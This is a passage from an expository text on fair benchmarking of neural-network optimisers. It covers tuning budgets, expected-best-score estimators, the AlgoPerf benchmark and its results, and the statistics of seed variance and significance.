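Adding hyperparameters to a search helps an optimiser only if the researcher runs enough trials to find good values for them. A comparison can therefore depend on the tuning budget as well as the search space. Researchers who say they tuned two optimisers equally may mean that they gave both the same number of trials, that they gave both the same amount of computation, or that they tuned each one until its results stopped improving.

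### Equal trials, equal computation or unlimited tuning

These three rules can each produce a different winner. Suppose that three optimisers are compared on one workload by random search. A poor setting gives 80 per cent accuracy with any of them, but they differ in how common their good settings are, how accurate those settings are, and how long a run takes:

| Optimiser | Share of good settings | Accuracy of good settings | Time per run |
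|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 90% | 1 hour |
| B | 5% | 92% | 1 hour |
| C | 10% | 91% | 15 minutes |

If a share p of the settings is good, k random trials find at least one good setting with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For A, ten trials succeed with probability 0.944, so its expected best accuracy is 80 + 10 × 0.944, or 89.4 per cent. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Optimiser | 10 trials each | 10 hours each | Unlimited tuning |
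|---|---|---|---|
| A | **89.4%** | 89.4% | 90% |
| B | 84.8% | 84.8% | **92%** |
| C | 87.2% | **90.8%** | 91% |

When each optimiser gets ten trials, A wins because its good settings are easy to find. When each gets ten hours instead, C wins because it completes 40 runs in that time. B gives the best result at its best settings, but it needs 35 trials before its expected result overtakes A's.

Each rule suits a different purpose. Equal computation best matches the situation of a practitioner with a fixed amount of hardware. Equal trials are simpler to arrange and do not depend on the efficiency of each optimiser's code, but they ignore how much computation each run takes. Unlimited tuning shows what an optimiser can achieve, which is roughly what Choi and colleagues wanted to know. It is also the easiest rule to apply unfairly, because somebody has to decide when the results have stopped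 improving, and researchers may stop tuning a competitor's method sooner than their own.

### The expected best score after k trials

A researcher can report the result for every budget up to the number of trials run, instead of choosing one budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to do this without extra training. The method uses the scores from a single random search to estimate the best score that a shorter search would have found on average.

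Suppose that the search consisted of N trials. Let F(v) be the share of them that scored v or less, and F⁻(v) the share that scored less than v. The best of k random trials is at most v only if all k of them are, which has probability F(v)ᵏ. The probability that the best is exactly v is therefore F(v)ᵏ − F⁻(v)ᵏ, and the expected best score is

E(k) = Σ v · [F(v)ᵏ − F⁻(v)ᵏ], summing over the different scores v

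Because of a misprint, the formula for F in the original paper divides by the length of the shorter search instead of by N, and Teja S and colleagues give a corrected version.

In a hypothetical example, optimisers D and E have five trials each. D scored 86, 87, 88, 89 and 90, and E scored 60, 70, 80, 90 and 94. If we draw k = 2 of E's trials at random with replacement, the best score is 94 with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. It is 90 with probability 0.8² − 0.6², or 0.28, and the probabilities for 80, 70 and 60 are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. E's expected best score is 85.8.

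| Trials k | D | E | D, unbiased | E, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0 | 78.8 | 88.0 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 88.8 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| 3 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| 4 | 89.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 93.2 |
| 5 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 94.0 |

By this formula, D is better with up to three trials and E is better with four or more. A paper that reported only the best of five trials would show E ahead, 94 to 90, and readers couldn't tell that D is the safer choice for someone who can run only two.

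The last two columns use a correction from Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020). *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* proves that the original estimate is too low on average when k is greater than 1. The original estimate treats the k trials as draws with replacement, so the same trial can come up twice and the simulated search covers fewer settings than a real one would. The unbiased version averages the best score over all groups of k different trials. The j-th lowest score is the best in C(j − 1, k − 1) of the C(N, k) possible groups, so its weight in the average is C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k). Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

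In the example, the two estimates give different winners at k = 3. Tang and colleagues found the same kind of error in simulations based on two real text classifiers. With 25 trials per classifier, the original estimate on average ranked the wrong one higher for k between 20 and 25.

However, removing the bias does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in a follow-up paper, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An unbiased estimate can vary more from one search to the next, and that variation also causes errors. All three estimates are least reliable when k is close to N, so a researcher who wants to report the curve up to 20 trials should run many more than 20.

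Crossing curves also occur in real experiments. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials for each of two models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected accuracy for up to about ten trials, and a convolutional network was better after that. They also compared three ways of representing words, this time measuring the budget in training time. One was best for budgets under two hours, another between about six hours and a day, and the third at ten days. Both experiments compared models, but the calculation is the same for optimisers.

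The formula requires independent random trials, so it does not apply to grid search or to a search that uses earlier results to choose the next setting. It also cannot predict results for more than N trials.

### Adam with one free hyperparameter

Teja S and colleagues used this method to compare ten variants of SGD, Adagrad and Adam on nine tasks. The variants differed in which hyperparameters were tuned. Eight of the tasks came from DeepOBS, and the ninth was training a recurrent network to classify film reviews.

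For each hyperparameter, they used the same search distribution on all tasks. To find it, they searched a very wide range on the DeepOBS tasks, kept every setting that came within 20 per cent of the best result, and fitted a distribution to those settings. They then ran many random trials for each optimiser and task, and calculated the expected best result for every smaller number of trials.

At every budget, Adam with only its step size tuned was the most likely to give the best result on a randomly chosen task. With few trials, the SGD variants were about 20 per cent worse on average, and the gap was still about 10 per cent at the largest budgets. Adam with all four constants tuned started further behind but came within 2 to 3 per cent as the budget grew.

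The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives an average of the best accuracy so far over the whole search, with more weight on the early trials:

| Task | Adam, step size only | Adam, all constants | SGD with fixed momentum and weight decay | The same SGD with a tuned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 77.3% | 81.0% | **82.1%** |
| CIFAR-100 | **42.0%** | 38.1% | 38.8% | 39.2% |
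| Film reviews | **85.9%** | 83.4% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| *War and Peace* | **56.9%** | 54.2% | 53.9% | 49.6% |

SGD's optional hyperparameters included weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Although Adam was the "most reliable" optimiser, SGD did better on CIFAR-10.

Teja S and colleagues attribute Adam's advantage to the width of its range of good step sizes. On *War and Peace* and two image-generation tasks, Adam and SGD had similar best results, but Adam came close to its best over a wider range of step sizes, so a random trial was more likely to work with Adam. On CIFAR-10 the two ranges were about equally wide, and SGD's best result was slightly better.

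Tuning more hyperparameters tended to help only with more trials. On the classification tasks, with up to 16 trials, tuning only the step size gave better average results for both Adam and SGD. With more trials, tuning more hyperparameters gave better results on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. Choi and colleagues had found no such disadvantage to tuning more hyperparameters. Teja S and colleagues attribute that finding to the hand-chosen search spaces.

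Their own protocol also relies on prior knowledge. They fitted the search distributions on most of the tasks they later used in the comparison, and did not count those runs in the budget. A small budget therefore probably looks more effective in these results than it would on an unfamiliar task. They also drew the step size and momentum constant separately, although the two interact. When they drew the step size together with the ratio α/(1 − β), SGD improved at small budgets but remained well behind Adam. Measuring the budget in computation instead of trials changed almost nothing.

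### Tuning one optimiser or trying several

Schmidt and colleagues asked what a practitioner gains from tuning at all. They took fifteen popular optimisers and eight DeepOBS workloads and gave each optimiser four budgets:

- one run at the default settings
- 25 random trials
- 50 random trials
- 75 trials, the last 25 of them from a narrower range around the best fifth of the first 50

The benchmark repeated these experiments with four step-size schedules: constant, smooth decay, decay with periodic restarts, and a warm-up followed by a flat middle and a final decline. It took 53,760 runs in total, or 112 for each combination of optimiser, workload and schedule.

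With a constant step size, 50 tuning trials improved the median result by only about 3.4 per cent over the defaults. Using 75 trials with the warm-up schedule raised this to about 5.2 per cent. Individual cases varied widely, and some optimisers gained nothing from a larger budget on some workloads.

Because the gains from tuning were modest, running several optimisers at their default settings and keeping the best result did about as well as tuning a single one. Even trying just Adam and AdaBound at their defaults gave a result within the range of the fifteen tuned optimisers on all but the two image-generation workloads. The defaults for SGD and both forms of momentum were often poor, so this approach depends on including adaptive methods.

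When a new optimiser beats Adam at Adam's default settings, the improvement may be no larger than the improvement from tuning Adam or trying a few other optimisers. Schmidt and colleagues found no optimiser that was clearly best across the workloads, and the rankings changed with the budget and the schedule.

Default settings can also hide earlier tuning, as AdaBound's built-in final step size may do. Schmidt and colleagues caution that they tested neither ImageNet nor transformers, so their results may not carry over to very different networks. Where no guidance existed, they gave similar hyperparameters similar search ranges across optimisers, which can disadvantage an optimiser that needs a different range.

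### The objection to random search

Random search runs every trial to the end, even hopeless ones. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Progress Have We Made in Neural Network Training?*, argue that this exaggerates how much compute tuning takes. A user who sees SGD diverge after a few steps stops the run and tries a smaller step size. An optimiser with many bad settings may therefore take little compute to tune if those settings are easy to recognise early.

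They propose measuring tuning cost with Hyperband, a search method that stops weak trials early. One round of it, for runs of up to 27 passes through the training data, works like this:

1. Draw 27 random settings and train each for 1 pass.
2. Keep the best 9 and train them for 3 passes.
3. Keep the best 3 and train them for 9 passes.
4. Train the best one for all 27 passes.

Each stage takes 27 passes, so the whole round takes 108, the same as four complete runs. Random search would have tried only four settings in that many passes. Some good settings improve slowly at first, so Hyperband adds further rounds that begin with fewer settings and train them for longer before discarding any. In this example, all the rounds together try 49 settings in about as many passes as 16 complete runs.

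To test whether Hyperband resembles how people tune, Xiong and colleagues asked participants to find the best of ten step sizes for SGD on CIFAR-10. Participants could stop or pause runs whenever they liked. Their average progress was closer to Hyperband's than to random search's. The ten values ran from 0.00000001 to 10, so many were useless and easy to reject. Early stopping would probably have helped less on a grid of plausible values.

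Under this protocol SGD did much better on images. These are some of the results, again as averages over the search that favour early progress:

| Task | SGD, step size only | Adam, step size only | SGD, all hyperparameters | Adam, all hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 88.9% | 90.4% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 66.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| Sentence pairs, accuracy | 69.9% | 84.9% | 71.5% | 85.2% |
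| Labelling a protein network, F1 score | 76.8% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 92.6% |

On the two image tasks, SGD and Adam were within two points of each other, whichever hyperparameters were tuned. Adam stayed well ahead at fine-tuning a language model on sentence pairs. On the protein network, SGD caught up only with the larger search space.

Xiong and colleagues credit early stopping for SGD's improvement over the earlier results, which is plausible, but their experiments also differed in other ways. They used a single search space for all optimisers and trained a much larger network on CIFAR-100 than Teja S and colleagues, whose accuracy on that dataset stayed below 50 per cent. Separating these causes would require comparing random search and Hyperband on the same networks. Early stopping is also biased towards optimisers that make fast progress at the start.

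### AlgoPerf and the search space as part of the algorithm

AlgoPerf is a benchmark in which inventors submit complete training algorithms and the organisers run them all on the same hardware. A working group at MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, designed it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules and the reasons for them.

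They regard an update rule with free hyperparameters as a template, because nobody can run it until someone has chosen values or a way of finding them. To show how much this choice matters, they tuned AdamW with two search spaces, one inside the other:

| Search space | Step size | Weight decay | 1 − β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Broad | 0.000005 to 0.02 | 0.000005 to 2 | 0.001 to 1 |

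They ran 100 trials from each of two search spaces, one narrow and one broad, on eight workloads and simulated many searches of 20 trials. The narrow space gave the better median result on all eight. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error was 23.3 per cent with the narrow space and 24.3 per cent with the broad one. For a vision transformer, it was 22.0 and 23.6 per cent respectively.

The broad space contains every setting in the narrow one, but on a logarithmic scale only about a tenth of its settings have both a step size and a weight decay within the narrow ranges. A search of 20 trials therefore tries about two settings from the narrow space. A researcher could make AdamW look worse as a baseline by choosing the broad space, and could defend the choice as more thorough.

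Dahl and colleagues conclude that the search space and the tuning procedure are part of the algorithm, much as Teja S and colleagues had argued. In AlgoPerf, whoever submits an optimiser also supplies its search space, which must be the same for every workload, so a bad choice hurts the submission's results.

The optimisers must also be tuned for the same goal. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW for ResNet-50 twice, once for runs of 186,666 steps and once for runs of 233,333. The final errors were almost the same (22.7 and 22.6 per cent), but the longer run took 25 per cent more steps to get there because its step size decayed more slowly. If a new optimiser reached that error in 200,000 steps, it would look faster than the longer AdamW run and slower than the shorter one. Published baselines often aim for the lowest error within a generous number of steps, so they are poor evidence of how fast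 an optimiser can be.

### Two rulesets and one score

AlgoPerf measures how long an algorithm takes to reach a fixed validation score on each workload. It has two separate leaderboards.

Under the external-tuning rules, the organisers draw several hyperparameter settings from the submitted search space, train with each and record how long the fastest run takes to reach the target. They repeat this search five times and use the median of the recorded times. The 2023 design allowed 20 trials per search, but the first competition cut this to five.

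Under the self-tuning rules, a submission gets no separate tuning trials. It must use one configuration for all workloads or adjust itself during training, and any time spent on adjustment counts towards its training time. In the first competition, submissions had three times as long to reach each target as under the external tuning rules, and in the 2026 round they had 1.5 times as long.

To combine the workloads, the organisers divide each submission's time by the fastest time on that workload. They then plot the share of workloads on which this ratio is below τ, for τ from 1 to 4, and use the area under the curve as the score. If r is the ratio on one workload, this amounts to

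score = (1/W) Σ (4 − r)/3

where W is the number of workloads and the sum includes only those on which the submission reached the target with r below 4. The fastest submission on a workload earns a full point, one that takes twice as long earns two thirds, and one that misses the target earns nothing.

The score therefore rewards reliability more than record speed. It also depends on the other entries, because one very fast entry lowers the scores of all the others on that workload.

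### The first competition

The first competition drew 18 submissions from ten teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that a distributed version of Shampoo won under the external rules and was on average about 28 per cent faster than the baseline, NAdamW (NAdam with a separate weight-decay step). It was fastest on only two of the eight main workloads, but it trained nearly all of them reliably.

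With only five trials, results depended a lot on chance. The rules required a submission to reach the target in at least three of its five searches, and only one submission did so on ResNet-50. Shampoo and the baseline each reached the target in only one or two searches.

Schedule-Free AdamW won under the self-tuning rules and was the only entry to beat the baseline there. It replaces the usual decaying step size with a running average of the weights, so the user does not have to set the length of the run in advance. On the seven workloads that both completed, it was about 10 per cent faster than the NAdamW baseline, which had five tuning trials, and about 24 per cent slower than Shampoo, measured as the share of time Shampoo saved. It would have ranked eighth under the external tuning rules. So a good optimiser without workload-specific tuning can beat an ordinary one with a small tuning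 budget, although the best tuned entry was clearly faster.

### The 2026 results

The results in Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, cover 13 self-tuning submissions on nine workloads, including a new one in language modelling. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again. The table gives some of the entries, with the rank each would have had if every target had been 10 per cent easier:

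| Submission | Score | Targets reached | Rank | Rank with easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | 0.568 | 6 of 9 | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW | 0.519 | 6 of 9 | 2 | 7 |
| NAdamW, earlier baseline | 0.451 | 5 of 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Muon | 0.423 | 4 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| AdEMAMix, working as designed | 0.246 | 3 of 9 | 12 | 2 |
| DiLoCo with a single worker | 0.130 | 2 of 9 | 13 | 13 |

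The winner missed the language modelling target, and no entry reached the ResNet-50 target. The same version of Schedule-Free AdamW, written for a different software library, scored 0.441 and came fifth, so the ranking depends on the implementation as well as the method.

The second-placed entry, which used AdEMAMix, shows what tuning can do. AdEMAMix extends AdamW with a second, much slower running average of the gradients, which it phases in during a warm-up. In this entry the warm-up lasted 500,000 steps, but the workloads ran for only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the slow average had almost no influence and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry matched the warm-up to the length of each run, so that the slow average did contribute, and came twelfth. Anyone who read only the names on the leaderboard would have wrongly credited the slow average for the second place.

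Hyperparameters also explain much of Muon's result. Muon adjusts the update for each weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction. One Muon entry scored 0.285 and another 0.423. When the organisers swapped parts between the two entries, a faster implementation added less than 0.05, while the better hyperparameters added 0.109.

### One setting for every workload

The self-tuning rules still allow a submitter to spend months searching for a single configuration, as long as it is the same for every workload. Dahl and colleagues accept this uncounted effort because they think a setting that works on many different workloads will probably work on new ones too.

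It is worth measuring separately how much an optimiser loses by using one setting on every workload. In 2023, Dahl and colleagues ran the same 100 settings of each optimiser on eight workloads, then picked the setting that fell least short of the best result on its worst workload. On that workload, the chosen setting was still 16.9 per cent worse than the best result for NAdamW, 19.5 per cent for AdamW and 23.9 per cent for SGD with momentum.

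The 2026 round repeated the exercise with training speed. For each of four optimisers, the organisers ran 100 settings on all nine workloads. A setting's score on a workload was the time limit divided by the time it needed to reach the target. If a run had not reached the target, they extrapolated its progress and gave it a score of zero if it would have needed more than twice the limit. They then compared the single setting with the highest average score to the average obtained by choosing the best setting for each workload:

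| | NAdamW | DiLoCo | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best common setting | 0.989 | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.583 |
| Best setting for each workload | 1.509 | 1.279 | 1.973 | 1.403 |
| Share kept by the common setting | 65.5% | 61.4% | 47.0% | 41.5% |
| Settings with an average score of 0.2 or less | 70% | 1% | 71% | 85% |

DiLoCo, which runs AdamW and adds a larger momentum step every 50 to 150 steps, had a low failure rate and the highest expected best score for budgets of up to five trials. These results make it look easy to tune, but the low failure rate may come mostly from a narrow search range, as with the two search spaces for AdamW. DiLoCo's step sizes ranged only from 0.0003 to 0.001, a factor of about three, while NAdamW's covered a factor of 500 and AdEMAMix's a factor of 10,000. The failure rates are also hard to relate to the size of the search because the published descriptions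 disagree on how many hyperparameters were free, giving both three and seven for NAdamW and both five and nine for Muon.

This problem affects the comparison between NAdamW and Muon less, because their step-size ranges were similarly wide. NAdamW was slightly faster on average when each optimiser used one setting for all workloads, but Muon was about 30 per cent ahead when each used the best of 100 settings for each workload. The ranking of the two can therefore depend on whether a benchmark allows tuning for each workload.

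## Repeating runs over random seeds

A trial's score depends on its seed as well as its hyperparameters. If a search runs each setting with only one seed, the winner may be the best setting or just a good one with a lucky seed. Repeating runs with different seeds helps distinguish these cases, but each repeat takes as much compute as trying a new setting.

### What a seed changes

The seed usually determines the initial weights, the order of the examples, the random changes to images (augmentation), and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step. It normally doesn't affect the split into training, validation and test sets or the researcher's chosen hyperparameters.

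Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured these sources of variation on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and two text tasks. They varied one source at a time, using 200 seeds for each. Drawing new training and test sets caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples. Ordinary replications keep one data split, so they miss the largest source of variation.

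The variation from separate sources of randomness does not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two sources were independent, their combined standard deviation would have been 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but a plausible explanation is that training amplifies any small disturbance into a similar spread of results. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the initial weights can cause as much variation as a new seed, although this depended on the length of training.

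This sensitivity also means that fixing the seed does not guarantee identical results. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), language-model runs repeated with the same nominal seed differed by up to 0.0029 in validation loss. Bouthillier and colleagues also got different results from different graphics processors and software versions.

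### Measured variation between seeds

The studies with the most runs use small image networks, which train in seconds or minutes. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with up to 10,000 seeds and fine-tuned larger networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. Jordan trained a similar nine-layer network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths.

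| Workload | Runs | Standard deviation | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Picard, short training | 10,000 | 0.23 points | 1.82 points |
| CIFAR-10, Picard, longer training | 500 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10, Jordan, 4 passes through the data | 60,000 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Jordan, 64 passes | 60,000 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, Picard, fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

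The gap between the best and worst run grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for planning a comparison. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, two single runs of the same setting differ by more than half a point about 8 per cent of the time. Much of this variation comes from chance in how a run does on the particular test images, but it still affects a comparison.

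The standard deviation also depends on the step size. Jordan ran 1,000 trainings at each of several step sizes. A step size of 0.5 gave both the highest average accuracy and the smallest standard deviation, 0.148 points. Doubling the step size raised the standard deviation to 0.168. Two optimisers, or two settings of one optimiser, can therefore need separate estimates of the standard deviation.

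For language models, researchers usually report validation loss and rarely run many seeds. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.0027 over five seeds for a 50-million-parameter model. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.006 for four optimisers on a 125-million-parameter model, with three seeds each. With only three seeds, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, if the losses are normally distributed.

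### The smallest difference that a few seeds can establish

If single runs have a standard deviation σ, the average of n runs has a standard error of

σ/√n

This is the typical distance between the average and the true mean. For the difference between two independent averages, the squared errors add:

√(σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B)

If each optimiser has n seeds and the same standard deviation σ across seeds, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is σ√(2/n). For σ = 0.2 points and n = 10, this is 0.089 points.

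Researchers commonly call a difference significant if two equally good optimisers would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If the researcher knows σ in advance, the difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the researcher must estimate σ from the same runs, the multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution and rises to 2.78 for three seeds per optimiser, 2.31 for five and 2.10 for ten.

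| Seeds per optimiser | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference | True difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.163 points | 0.45 points | 0.61 points |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The last column matters when planning an experiment. If the true difference is 0.19 points, a comparison with ten seeds per optimiser will detect it only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 0.19 as above it.

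The calculation can also run the other way, from a difference to a number of seeds. To find a true difference Δ 80 per cent of the time, each optimiser needs approximately

n = 15.7 σ²/Δ²

With σ = 0.2, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes 16 seeds per optimiser, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 63. Noisier training requires far more seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to improving language models by reinforcement learning (training on rewards), gives a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99 seeds per method.

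Bouthillier and colleagues suggest using the probability that a run of A beats a run of B instead. They recommend concluding that A is better only if the data rule out a probability of 50 per cent and are compatible with one above 75 per cent. For normally distributed scores with σ = 0.2, a probability of 75 per cent corresponds to a true difference of 0.19 points. They calculate that 29 runs are enough to detect such an advantage 95 per cent of the time. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about three quarters of the real improvements.

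Comparing many optimisers at once makes false positives more likely. Fifteen optimisers form 105 pairs, so even if they were all equally good, the 5 per cent rule would produce about five significant differences on average. A benchmark of that size therefore needs a stricter threshold.

### Standard deviations and confidence intervals

A result such as 93.0 ± 0.2 can have two meanings. If 0.2 is the standard deviation, about two thirds of single runs should fall between 92.8 and 93.2, however many seeds the researcher uses. If 0.2 is the half-width of a 95 per cent confidence interval, it describes the uncertainty of the mean and will shrink with more seeds.

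With a standard deviation of 0.2, the confidence interval for one mean runs from 92.5 to 93.5 with three seeds and from 92.86 to 93.14 with ten. The interval is therefore much wider than the standard deviation band with three seeds and narrower with ten.

Judging a comparison by whether the standard deviation bands overlap can mislead readers in both directions. Suppose optimiser A averages 93.0 and B averages 93.3. Their bands overlap, but with ten seeds each the difference of 0.3 is significant. If B averages 93.42 instead, the bands no longer overlap, but with three seeds each the difference of 0.42 is below the 0.45 needed for significance.

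*The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) compares Adam with a variant called TR-Adam on a small language model, using three seeds, and states that its error figures are standard deviations. TR-Adam had a higher loss than Adam at β = 0.90 and 0.92 and a lower loss at 0.95 and 0.97. At 0.95 the difference was at most 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.002 for each method. Three seeds are too few to establish a difference below about 0.0045 at that noise level, so the order at 0.95 is uncertain.

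A non-significant difference does not show that two optimisers are equally good. To support a claim of equivalence, a researcher chooses a margin too small to matter and checks whether all the plausible differences lie within it. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) uses such a test to conclude that two network designs are equivalent to within 0.01 in loss. Three seeds were enough for this test because the runs varied so little.

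### Pairing runs by seed

A researcher can run both optimisers with the same list of seeds and analyse the difference within each seed. If ρ is the correlation between their scores, the variance of that difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

If both optimisers' results have the same standard deviation, pairing seeds multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their results across seeds. At ρ = 0.5 and ten seeds, the standard error falls from 0.089 to 0.063 points. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows for simulations that pairing helps only if the correlation is positive, meaning that seeds that produce good results with one optimiser tend to do so with the other.

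Pairing also leaves fewer independent values for estimating the noise. Three pairs give only three differences, so the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30. Pairing therefore narrows the confidence interval only if ρ is above about 0.58 with three seeds, or 0.14 with ten.

*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* tests NorMuon, a variant of Muon, with and without the schedule-free method. It gives the individual losses, so readers can check whether pairing would have helped.

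| Optimiser | Seed 1337 | Seed 1338 | Seed 1339 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.354 | 3.348 | 3.348 |
| NorMuon | 3.292 | 3.305 | 3.304 |
| Schedule-free NorMuon | 3.318 | 3.320 | 3.316 |

The seed that gave AdamW its worst result gave NorMuon its best. The per-seed differences between the two optimisers have a standard deviation of 0.011, whereas independent runs with the same spreads would give about 0.008. Pairing the runs by seed made this comparison slightly noisier, although three seeds are too few to measure the correlation well.

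The paired confidence interval for schedule-free NorMuon's advantage over AdamW is 0.022 to 0.042, which leaves little doubt that the advantage is real. Ordinary NorMuon's advantage over the schedule-free version has an interval of −0.001 to 0.036, so it narrowly misses significance, even though ordinary NorMuon did better on all three seeds. Two equally good optimisers would finish in the same order on all three seeds a quarter of the time, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With six seeds, the probability would fall to 3 per cent.

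Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing runs wherever possible. Pairing is most promising when it removes a large shared source of variation, such as a new data split for each repetition. Sharing initial weights and data order may help less, because small differences between two runs grow during training. But it takes no extra computation, and the researcher can still treat the runs as independent if that was the plan from the start.

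### Why the winning score is partly luck

Suppose a researcher tries k settings with one seed each and keeps the highest score. If all the settings are equally good and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the winning score exceeds the true mean by m_k σ on average, where

m_k = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The formula adds up the cases in which one score equals x and the other k − 1 fall below it.

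| Settings tried, k | 3 | 7 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, in standard deviations | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 |

If seven step sizes all have a true accuracy of 93.0 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best will score about 93.27 per cent. The best of three would score about 93.17 per cent. Reporting these scores directly gives the optimiser with seven trials an advantage of 0.1 points that is unrelated to its quality.

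On a real grid, most step sizes usually perform too poorly to win by luck, so k should count only those that perform close to the best. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of seeds per setting. Algorithms with more hyperparameters tend to receive the most optimistic scores.

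### What fresh seeds can and cannot correct

Rerunning the winning setting with new seeds gives a score that is not inflated by luck in the search, because the new runs played no part in the selection. Rerunning only the winner cannot recover a better setting that lost in the search because of an unlucky seed.

Suppose the true accuracies of ten settings are normally distributed around 92.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and seeds add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The scores in the search then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36 points, and the winner scores on average 1.54 × 0.36 = 0.55 points above the mean. On average, 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.2²), or 69 per cent, of this lead is real, so the winner's true accuracy is 0.38 points above the mean. The setting with the highest true accuracy is on average 0.46 points above the mean.

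| Seeds per setting in the search | Winner's score in the search | Winner's true accuracy | True accuracy of the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.05% | 92.88% | 92.96% |
| 3 | 92.99% | 92.93% | 92.96% |
| 10 | 92.97% | 92.95% | 92.96% |

With one seed per setting, the search overstates the winning setting's performance by 0.17 points, and rerunning that setting with fresh seeds corrects this. The remaining loss of 0.08 points comes from choosing the wrong setting, and only a better search can reduce it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism of the usual two-stage method, that it can measure the selected setting accurately and still misjudge the optimiser's best performance.

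Schmidt and colleagues retuned two of their fifteen optimisers, RMSProp and Adadelta, with new seeds. The second search sometimes selected a different setting, which shifted the results of all ten final runs and could change an optimiser's rank on a single workload. These changes tended to average out over the eight workloads.

More trials do not always improve the final result either. With a constant step size, their version of momentum with Lookahead, which averages in a slower copy of the weights, reached 82.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 after 25 trials but only 74.0 per cent after 75. The larger search included the first 25 trials, so its winner must have scored at least as well on the validation data with the tuning seed, but it did worse on the test data over ten seeds.

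Ten replications of one winner therefore understate the uncertainty about a tuned optimiser. Bouthillier and colleagues express this with a correlation ρ between runs that share one search. If V is the variance of a single run, the average of k such runs has the variance

V/k + (k − 1)ρV/k

The first term approaches zero as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and ρ = 0.2, ten runs give a standard error of 0.106 points instead of 0.063, and more runs cannot bring it below 0.089.

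The complete remedy is to repeat the hyperparameter search for every final run, but this usually takes too much computing time. In one study, 100 repetitions, each with its own search, took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for a single search followed by 100 final runs. With a single search, varying only the initial weights gave an estimate no more precise than one from two full repetitions, regardless of the number of runs. Also varying the data split, data order and other random choices made the estimate more precise without adding computing time.

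### Designs for searching and reporting

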